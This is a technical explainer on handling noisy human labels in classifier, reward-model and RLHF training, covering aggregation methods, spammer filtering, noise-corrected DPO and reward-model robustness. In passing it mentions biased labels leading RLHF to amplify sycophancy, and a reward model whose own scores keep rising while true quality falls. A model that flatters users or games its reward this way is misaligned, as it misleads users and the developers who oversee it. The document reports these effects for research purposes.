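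Relabelling is also more worthwhile when the items themselves are expensive. If an item costs three times as much as a label, getting five labels for it instead of one only doubles the total cost, from four times the price of a label to eight. At that price, with labels that were right 60% of the time, buying five labels per item beat spending the same money on more items with one label each on 11 of the 12 datasets, and tied on the other. The case for relabelling is therefore stronger for robot videos, which take time to record, than for chatbot replies, which cost almost nothing to generate.

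Buyers can save more by choosing which items to relabel, but picking the items with the most divided votes works badly. This method uses many labels on a few items and never relabels items on which the first workers agreed by chance. If workers are right 60% of the time and both answers are equally common, three matching labels are still wrong 23% of the time.

Sheng and colleagues instead estimate how likely more votes are to overturn the majority. They start by treating every possible share of "yes" votes as equally likely, update this with the votes received, and calculate the probability that the true share is on the other side of 50%. A 2–1 vote scores 0.31 and a 12–8 vote scores 0.19, so the 2–1 item gets the next label even though its votes are less evenly split. They also measure how unsure a set of trained classifiers is about each item, and combine the two scores by taking the square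 root of their product.

| How the extra labels were allocated | Average accuracy over 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| Evenly | 73.7% |
| To items with uncertain votes | 76.4% |
| To items the classifiers were unsure about | 78.8% |
| By both measures combined | 79.5% |

The simulated workers in these experiments were all equally accurate, found every item equally hard and made mistakes independently. Real workers who share a habit would all give an item the same wrong label, and the rule based on votes would not correct it.

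*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a simple rule for when to stop buying labels for an item. Buying stops when confidence in the answer passes a threshold or the number of labels reaches a maximum. The maximum prevents a few items that never reach the threshold from using up the budget.

A buyer may also have to choose between many cheap labels and a few expert ones, and the best choice can depend on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at 10 cents, and fine-tuned language models on five yes-or-no tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, buying only good ones worked best with more than $1,024, and a mixture worked best in between. These thresholds depend on the tasks and prices used.

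### Estimating each worker's errors

To give better workers more weight, the buyer has to know who they are. Gold questions can show this, and so can the noise scores from the pilot, which count how often a worker departs from the majority. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate the true answers and the workers' error rates together. They designed the method for patient records, where nobody knows a patient's true answer. It works as follows:

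1. Guess the true label of each item, for example from the share of votes for each answer.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how common each true label is and to draw up a table of confusions for each worker, which records how often they give each answer when the true label is "yes" and when it is "no".
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

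Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl label whether each of 100 photographs shows a tin of soup. Carl always says "yes" without looking. Ana and Ben agree on "yes" for 40 photographs and "no" for 48. They disagree on the other 12, and each says "yes" to six of those.

Based on the vote shares, the 40 photographs each have a 100% chance of showing a tin, the 48 have a 33% chance because only Carl said "yes", and the 12 have a 67% chance. That makes 40 + 16 + 8 = 64 expected tins and 36 expected photographs without one. Ana said "yes" to all of the 40 and to six of the 12, and those six count as four tins and two mistakes. She therefore said "yes" to 44 of the 64 expected tins and to two of the other 36 photographs. Ben's figures are the same.

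| Worker | Says "yes" when there is a tin | Says "yes" when there is no tin |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 69% | 6% |
| Ben | 69% | 6% |
| Carl | 100% | 100% |

For each photograph, the method multiplies the share of photographs with tins by each worker's chance of giving their answer if there is a tin, and does the same for no tin. For the 48 photographs to which Ana and Ben said "no", the products are

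tin: 0.64 × 0.3125 × 0.3125 × 1 = 0.0625

no tin: 0.36 × 0.944 × 0.944 × 1 = 0.321

The new probability of a tin is 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.321) = 16%. Carl's answer multiplies both lines by one, so it no longer affects the result.

| Photographs | Ana and Ben's answers | Chance of a tin, from vote shares | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Both "yes" | 100% | 99.6% |
| 48 | Both "no" | 33% | 16% |
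| 12 | One of each | 67% | 88% |

The last row is a problem because the method now gives these photographs a fairly high probability of showing tins, even though Ana and Ben disagree about them and Carl's vote no longer counts. Carl's votes had pushed the first guess towards "yes", so the tables came out as if Ana and Ben often miss tins but rarely report one that isn't there. Further rounds leave the 12 photographs at "yes", but they would have ended up at "no" if Carl had always said "no".

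The buyer needs a third worker who looks at the photographs. Two attentive workers can produce four combinations of answers, but the shares of those combinations sum to one, so only three of them are independent. The model has five unknowns, which are two error rates for each worker and the share of photographs with tins. With three attentive workers, there are seven independent shares and seven unknowns, which is enough to estimate the unknowns if the workers' errors are independent and they do better than chance.

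### When the estimates go wrong

Workers who label only a few items are hard to score. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies by 227 people. The average reliability score was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. A few people scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few items for a stable estimate, so a buyer would have almost no evidence for dismissing them.

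Workers who collude, or who copy from the same chatbot, cause the opposite problem by looking too reliable. If two workers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, and the two possible answers are equally common, matching answers have a 94% chance of being right. If one worker copied the other, the chance is still 80%. The method assumes independence, so it counts the copy as additional evidence. Schemes that pay workers for agreement have the same weakness.

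The standard method also treats all items as equally hard. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) found that the method fails to reproduce patterns in real ratings. They added terms for how difficult each item is, how well it separates good workers from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess.

More complex methods may bring little benefit when the workers are already good. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) points out that buyers often collect five or more labels per item from workers they have screened. Under these conditions, majority voting was very competitive, and methods based on confusion matrices had lower average accuracy across datasets. The more complex methods are most likely to help when workers differ a lot and each labels many items.

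### When disagreement is information

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every item has one true label. If 30% of people consistently find a certain kind of joke offensive, the method will treat the majority's view as the truth, give these people low scores and give their votes less weight. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups, and argues that disagreement can reflect ambiguity or different values instead of error.

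Attempts to remove careless workers can also remove genuine disagreement. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. One contained 123 people's judgments of whether 350 conversations were harmful, and the other 207 Mechanical Turk workers' opinions about their work. The filters often removed genuine workers who disagreed with the others, rather than spammers. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of people, although spammers made up 15% of one group and 19% of the other. When they removed more, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine workers.

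Most of the spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, as Carl does, but many filters look for people who answer at random. Someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with others quite often on a subjective task. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend also using response times, past approval rates and questions with known answers. They had only two datasets, because most researchers who remove spammers don't keep the data.

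One way to combine workers' labels is to keep the distribution of their answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns the votes on a comparison into a "soft label" and counts each tie as half a vote for each side. Two votes for reply A, one for reply B and one tie give a label of 62.5% in favour of A. A majority vote would record a 60% preference and a 95% preference alike as wins for A, although under the Bradley-Terry model the first implies a lead of 0.4 points and the second a lead of 2.9.

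There is some experimental support for training on all of an item's labels instead of only the majority label. Sheng and colleagues included a copy of each item for each different label it had received, weighted by the votes for that label. This did at least as well as majority voting on every dataset, and usually better, when labels were right 60% of the time, but it had no advantage when they were right 80% of the time. The simulated workers disagreed only because they made mistakes, so the gain came from recording uncertainty about the answer and doesn't show that a learner benefits from keeping differences of opinion.

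*Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels* (Vembu and Zilles, 2016) gives disputed items less weight, on the theory that they lie close to the boundary between two categories and are easy to get wrong. This is sensible for blurred photographs, but if the task were to label offensive jokes, the learner would learn least about the cases people argue over.

Whether to preserve workers' disagreement or average it out depends on the purpose, as with screening workers. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing disagreement that comes from lost concentration or unclear instructions, and keeping it when the task asks people to draw on their own beliefs. According to Coyne, RLHF developers often don't explain their choice.

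Many tasks involve both kinds of disagreement, and asking people the same question more than once can help separate them. Ghafouri and colleagues propose splitting the variance of the ratings into a part from people's own inconsistency and a part from consistent differences between people. If ratings of a reply have a variance of 500 across people, and one person's repeated ratings have a variance of 300, then only the remaining 200 reflects real differences between people.

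Keeping the distribution of votes also requires enough votes to estimate it. If people are evenly divided between two replies, four voters will split 3–1 or 4–0 about 63% of the time, so a soft label based on four votes is very rough.

### Judging anonymous users

Chatbot users who click on the better of two replies are experts on what they wanted, but nobody can give them gold questions or make them answer twice. The method in *Users as Annotators* instead judges them by how often they prefer the better of two unequal models. If careful people do so with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η does so with probability

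1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

The method describes each user's attentiveness with a value η, which ranges from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who is fully careful. It estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then works out each user's likely η from their choices. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it alternates between estimating hidden values and updating the model.

μ and η can't both be estimated from the clicks alone. A careful user chooses the better model 60% of the time if μ is 0.6, and so does a mostly careless one (η = 0.2) if μ is 1. The paper therefore assumes that the developer knows μ, and suggests estimating it by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons. With 50 comparisons and a true μ of 0.7, that estimate would typically be off by about 0.06, which could make all the users look more or less careful than they are.

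Each user also has to make many choices. Suppose μ is 0.7 and the developer keeps users who chose the better model at least 31 times out of 50. This rule would exclude about 8% of fully careful users and keep 6% of random clickers. With only ten choices each and a cutoff of seven, the rule would exclude 35% of the careful users and keep 17% of the clickers.

The researchers simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to make the careful choices. They trained a language model either on all the choices or only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and measured how often its replies beat the original model's.

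| How often careful users prefer the better model | All users | Most attentive 80%, as estimated | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models were equally good, filtering did not help, because careful and careless users both chose each model half the time. A very large gap in quality makes careless users easy to spot, but the researchers cite evidence that very weak replies make poor training examples. The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, so a test with real people could easily show smaller gains.

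### Recent results for preference comparisons

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adapts these ideas to comparisons made by paid workers. It estimates each item's score and each worker's reliability β together, without gold questions. It uses the Bradley-Terry model but multiplies the gap between two items' scores by β. If one item leads by two points, a worker with β = 1 chooses it 88% of the time, a random clicker (β = 0) half the time, and a saboteur who deliberately gives wrong answers (β = −1) 12% of the time. The method can therefore learn from saboteurs by reversing their votes. It outperformed other methods on real and synthetic data, by a large margin when there were many spammers. But reversing the sign of every score and every reliability gives the same predictions, so the data alone can't show whether saboteurs are the majority.

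This model has no term for a habit that workers share, such as clicking on the left. Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier model, FactorBT, which treats each choice as a mixture of the worker's real judgment and a response to irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen. FactorBT could remove some of the systematic error that remains after voting, if the buyer has varied the positions and recorded them.

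Huang and colleagues tested whether better aggregation leads to a better language model. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of replies. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the experts' majority label depends on the tie-breaking rule for about half the pairs. Huang and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's method to infer whether reply A was better, reply B was better or the two were tied. The method classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote. They left the 29% out of training and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable people agreed.

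The table shows win rates against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model was trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Win rates on the first benchmark are adjusted for length.

| How the researchers prepared the labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
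| Simple vote, without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Simple vote, weighted by agreement | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene estimates | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Dawid-Skene estimates, weighted by agreement | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the estimates, since weighting by agreement did little without them. Across two datasets, two language models and three training methods, the full procedure improved 32 of 36 results, 15 of them significantly. However, a language model judges the replies in both benchmarks, so the results don't directly show that people would prefer the replies.

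It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing which workers are reliable. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as one person, even though the first label on one pair may come from a different person than the first label on the next. The procedure still improved most results there, and it classified 32% of the pairs as ties, up from 12%. Leaving out closely disputed pairs may therefore explain part of the improvement on both datasets.

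## Training a learner on feedback that is still noisy

Voting and weighting still leave some wrong labels in the data, and many buyers can afford only one label per item. The harm to the learner depends partly on how many labels are wrong, but more on whether the errors favour one kind of answer.

### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose a share p of careful people prefer reply A to reply B, and a share e of labels, chosen at random, record the opposite of the careful answer. The share of labels that favour A is then

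(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Subtracting one half gives (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so flips multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e. A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The table shows the results when 80% of careful people prefer A.

| Labels flipped | Share of labels for A | A's lead in Bradley-Terry points | Labels needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
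| None | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 65% | 0.62 | 4 times |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 times |

The last column is roughly 1/(1 − 2e)². Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many labels. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, 100,000 labels carry about as much information as 25,000 clean ones.

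Even with unlimited data, randomly flipped labels change the scores. If 10% of labels are wrong, no reply can win more than 90% of them, so no reply's score can lead another's by more than 2.2 points. RLHF training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling that penalty, so the language model changes less than it should.

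### Errors that favour one kind of answer

Suppose 40% of careful people prefer the longer of two replies, and a quarter of workers always click on the longer one. The longer reply gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 55% of the labels. If a quarter of the labels were flipped at random instead, the longer reply would get 45%, and the shorter one would still get the majority.

More data makes the habit's effect worse. With 100 labels, the 55% has a sampling error of about five points, so the learner might still pick the right reply by chance. With 10,000 labels, the error is half a point, and the learner will almost certainly pick the wrong one. In this example, the habit reverses the result once more than one worker in six has it.

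The ratings of the two nuclear reactor prompts in the pilot section also leaned in one direction. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites research that found biased labels can lead RLHF to amplify sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the errors are random and the buyer knows how common they are, the training method can allow for them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for direct preference optimization (DPO). Instead of using a separate reward model, DPO gives each reply a score,

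β log(probability under the model being trained / probability under the starting model),

where β is a constant. For each comparison, the loss is L = −log σ(lead). The lead is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's, and σ is the function that turns a lead into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model. Training reduces the loss by making chosen replies more likely and rejected ones less likely.

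The corrected loss for a flip rate e is

[(1 − e) × L(label as recorded) − e × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e).

Suppose the model gives the better reply a lead of one point, and a quarter of labels are wrong.

| Recorded label | How often | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75% | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| Wrong | 25% | 1.31 | 1.81 |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.31 |

The corrected average, 0.31, is the loss that a clean label would give. In general, the terms for the reversed label cancel in the average, leaving the clean loss multiplied by (1 − e)² − e², which equals the 1 − 2e in the denominator. But the correction here doubles the gap between the loss for a right label and the loss for a wrong one, so each label affects the model more. The correction removes the bias but doesn't recover the lost information, and Chowdhury and colleagues find that it needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times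 as much data as ordinary DPO on clean labels.

Label smoothing, an older remedy, uses a plus sign where the corrected loss has a minus and leaves out the division. This makes the model less sure of every label. If 80% of careful people prefer A and a quarter of labels are wrong, 65% of the labels will favor A. Smoothing at the same 25% rate trains the model towards 57.5%, which is even further from 80%.

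Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier to supply the true preferences, then flipped 40% of the labels. The table shows the average sentiment of the finished reviews.

| Training method | Clean labels | Flipped labels, ordinary loss | Flipped labels, smoothing | Flipped labels, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
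| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

At this flip rate, the 10,000 training comparisons carried about as much information as 400 clean ones, which was evidently enough for such a simple task. The researchers also knew the flip rate because they had set it themselves.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

If a share q of labels favours A and the developer assumes a flip rate a, the corrected loss trains the model as though the true share were

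(q − a) / (1 − 2a).

Suppose again that the true share is 80%, the real flip rate is 25% and the data therefore show 65%.

| Assumed flip rate | Share the model learns towards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 35% | 100% |
| 40% | 125% |

Overestimating the error rate is riskier than underestimating it, which is fairly harmless and leaves some of the shrinkage in place. An overestimate can produce a corrected preference of, for example, 125%. No model can reach that target, so it can keep lowering the loss by endlessly widening the gap between the two options' scores. This can happen even at the correct rate if the model is large enough to memorize individual comparisons. A pair with a single label has an observed share of 100%, which the correction at 25% turns into 150%. Developers therefore need to stop training early or limit the model in some other way.

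For real data, developers have to guess the noise rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on HH-RLHF, the comparisons Anthropic collected for its helpful and harmless assistant, and 10% worked best. With a Llama 2 model and GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected loss improved the win rate by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing. Yet *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy.

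These figures may be compatible if most of the noise is in close comparisons. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong on clear pairs and 40% on close ones, and the developer assumes the average, 22.5%. The correction then overshoots to 124% for a clear pair that 95% of careful people agree on, but reaches only 54% for a close pair with a true share of 60%. Assuming a low rate at least avoids overcorrecting the clear pairs. *CleanRM* (2026) also argues that error rates differ between comparisons, and uses a small number of clean labels to correct the reward model.

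The correction can make one-sided errors worse. In the example with long replies, 15% of labels are wrong overall. A developer who assumes random flips at that rate will move the longer reply's share from 55% to 57%, further from the true share of 40%. A developer who knew that a quarter of workers always choose the longer reply could recover the true share with (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 40%. Knowing which replies the errors favor is therefore more useful than knowing how many errors there are.

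### Treating a trainer as right most of the time

A learner can make a similar allowance for live feedback. In policy shaping, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues proposed in *Policy Shaping* in 2013, a trainer marks an agent's actions as right or wrong, and the agent assumes that each mark is correct with a set probability C. If an action has received d more "right" marks than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

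C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

The agent multiplies this by the probability it would give the action based on its own experience, then rescales the results so they add up to one, as *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) explains.

Suppose a robot can grip a tin from the side or from above, and based on its experience alone it would choose the side grip 30% of the time. The robot assumes C = 0.8. The trainer marks a side grip as right, which gives that grip a feedback probability of 0.8, while the top grip stays at 0.5 because it has no marks. Multiplying each grip's probability from experience by its feedback probability gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the side grip and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the top grip, so the robot now chooses the side grip 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.35) = 41% of the time. If the trainer then marks a top grip as wrong, the top grip's feedback probability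 drops to 0.2 and the robot chooses the side grip 63% of the time.

The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an older method that used each mark directly as a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. It learned useful behaviour from consistent feedback but did worse when feedback was inconsistent. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), allowing for inconsistency helped policy shaping beat other methods when the feedback was simulated, and later researchers validated the method with human trainers.

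The agent needs a reasonable value for C, the probability that a mark is correct. If it assumes 0.95 when the trainer is right only 60% of the time, two "right" marks raise its estimate that an action is good to 99.7%, when the actual chance is 69%. It also treats each mark as independent evidence about one known action. If a trainer keeps making the same mistake, or delayed presses keep landing on the wrong action, the agent will gradually converge on a false conclusion.

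### Simulated teachers

Simulated teachers let researchers choose the errors and know the right answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) trained translation systems on a single rating per translation. The undistorted rating was the translation's BLEU score, from 0 to 1. They distorted the ratings in three ways: rounding them, adding random error, and making the rater harsh or generous.

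The researchers based the random error on Mechanical Turk workers' ratings of 7,200 translated sentences to make it realistic. Ratings varied most in the middle of the scale. For a translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100, the standard deviation was about 33. The researchers simulated a harsh or generous rater by raising the score to a power. For example, squaring lowers a score of 0.3 to 0.09.

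With undistorted ratings, one round of feedback improved German-to-English translation by 2.8 points and Chinese-to-English by 1.1, on a 100-point version of the scale.

| Distortion | Effect on the improvement |
|---|---|
| Six or more levels | None |
| Two levels | Smaller, but still at least a point |
| A fifth of the workers' variance | None |
| All of the workers' variance | About 30% smaller |
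| Most harsh or generous raters | At most 10% smaller |
| Very harsh rater (0.3 becomes 0.008) | Up to 35% smaller |

The results for rounding agree with the earlier calculation that using five levels loses little information when people are inconsistent. Harshness did little damage because a harsh rater still gives better translations higher scores. The experiment didn't include raters with a bias that would disrupt this ordering, such as a preference for long translations. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably depend on the sentence, whereas the errors they simulated depended only on its score.

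*Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback* (2020) applied the same distortions to choosing between translation systems. The distortions had little effect overall, but the most harmful was harshness rather than random error. One possible reason is that random errors average out over many ratings of the same system, while a harsh scale brings the systems' scores closer together.

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers, each with one weakness, for robots that learn from comparisons of short clips. One teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one skips pairs in which both clips are poor, and one calls clips of similar quality equal. Another gives each step of a clip 90% of the weight of the next step, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight. A fifth chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, so it makes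 more mistakes when the clips are similar in quality.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports results for several of these teachers with PEBBLE, a standard learning method, and also with the error rate raised to 30%. The first two columns show the simulated robots' walking scores, and the other two show success rates.

| Teacher | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Using a hammer |
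|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Calls close pairs equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skips pairs of poor clips | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Judges mainly the end of the clip | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

Wrong answers did far more harm than short-sightedness. With 10% wrong answers, the two-legged robot scored 749 and the button-pressing robot succeeded 93% of the time. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain because results varied a lot between runs, especially on the hammer task. Lee and colleagues found that, on the four-legged task, teachers who could skip or call a tie were more useful than one who always chose correctly, which is some evidence for giving people an "equal" button.

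### Dropping suspect labels

Cheng and colleagues designed RIME to find wrong labels during training. It relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions. If the reward model gives every correct label a probability of at least 90%, it must give every flipped label at most 10%, so labels below 10% are suspect. RIME calculates a similar cutoff from the labels it currently treats as correct, and makes it more lenient when the model's fit is uneven, especially early in training. It ignores labels below the cutoff, but reverses those with a probability below one in 1,000.

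With 30% of labels wrong, RIME did much better than PEBBLE alone on all four tasks.

| Method | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Using a hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE, dropping up to 30% of labels | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

On four-legged walking, though, it did hardly any better than the simpler method of dropping the labels that fit worst. That method's 30% limit matched the true error rate, an advantage a buyer wouldn't have.

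RIME doesn't require an estimate of the error rate, but it still needs more labels when more of them are wrong. With 500 labels, the two-legged robot's score fell from 909 at 10% errors to 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels at 30% raised the score to 741. By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, going from 10% to 30% errors takes four times as many labels, which would explain why doubling them only partly closed the gap.

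The method also needs a reward model that is mostly right before it uses that model to check the labels. If most labels favour long replies because of a shared habit, the model will learn that habit first. It will then flag the careful workers' labels as probably wrong, and may reverse them.

Cheng and colleagues also tried RIME with five students who knew nothing about robotics. The students made 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and nearly 40% of their answers contradicted an expert's scoring rule. With RIME, the robot still learned to do several backflips in a row, and it did much better than with PEBBLE. If the errors had been random flips, the 100 labels would have been worth about four clean ones, which seems too few to teach a backflip. So the students probably made most of their mistakes on pairs of similar quality, or had a slightly different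 idea of a good backflip from the expert's.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's comparisons contradicted the programmed reward on 60% of pairs in one dataset of a robot hand turning a pen, and on 55% in another. The researchers attributed their method's weak results there to noisy labels. As support, they randomly flipped labels in a different task and found that performance dropped as the flip rate neared 50%. But random choices would contradict the reward only about half the time. Unless the datasets are very small, a 60% rate suggests that people were consistently judging something other than what the reward measures, which random flips model poorly.

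Random label flips are still a common test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, uses them to represent noisy, subjective and contradictory labels.

### How much noise recent reward models tolerate

Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF after flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. With 10% flipped, the smaller model's accuracy on test comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% flipped it was still above 61%. The average margin by which the models scored the preferred reply above the other shrank much faster, halving at 16% flips for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. This roughly matches the flip formula, in which random flips preserve the order of the two scores but shrink the margin, halving it when 25% of labels are flipped.

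*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar tolerance in reward models trained on graded preferences. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered accuracy on the RewardBench test from 84% to 76%. With only two possible labels, half the random ones would be right by chance, so this is comparable to flipping about 25% of the labels. Shifting the labels systematically left accuracy between 81% and 85%, probably because a uniform shift, like that of a harsh rater, mostly preserves their order.

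Robots seem much more sensitive to labeling errors. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that some methods for training agents from comparisons lost up to 73% of their performance on some datasets when the error rate rose from 0 to 20%. The amount of data may explain much of the difference. At an error rate of 30%, Wu's 160,800 labels are equivalent to about 26,000 clean ones, while the 500 labels for a walking robot are equivalent to 80.

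To measure the effect on a finished system, Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, used the reward models to pick the best, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on clean labels. Their advantage over random replies shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. But even with the worst reward model, the scores it gave its own picks rose as the number of replies increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the system was improving.

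It also mattered which pairs were mislabeled. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads reversed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random (44%). Flipping the 30% with the largest leads reversed 23%. People make more mistakes on close pairs, but their mistakes should do less damage than Wu's flips. Wu reversed every close pair, while workers who can't tell two replies apart would get about half of them right.

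Asking workers to explain their choices is unlikely to catch errors. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 Prolific workers chose between chatbot replies and then justified their choices. In 200 cases, the screen showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had picked. Workers failed to object in 91% of these cases, though some of their explanations still described the reply they had chosen. One worker had chosen a reply that connected Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the other reply as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet.

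This means that workers may not notice if faulty software swaps their answers. It doesn't mean that 91% of ordinary labels are wrong, since the experimenter did the swapping. Wu describes a similar fault in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, where a scoring bug went unnoticed for months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

Statistical tests can detect flips that ordinary accuracy scores miss, but they require either several trained models or a reference known to be clean. A small set of carefully checked comparisons, kept out of training, could provide that reference and help the developer estimate the error rate and see which kinds of answer the errors favour.
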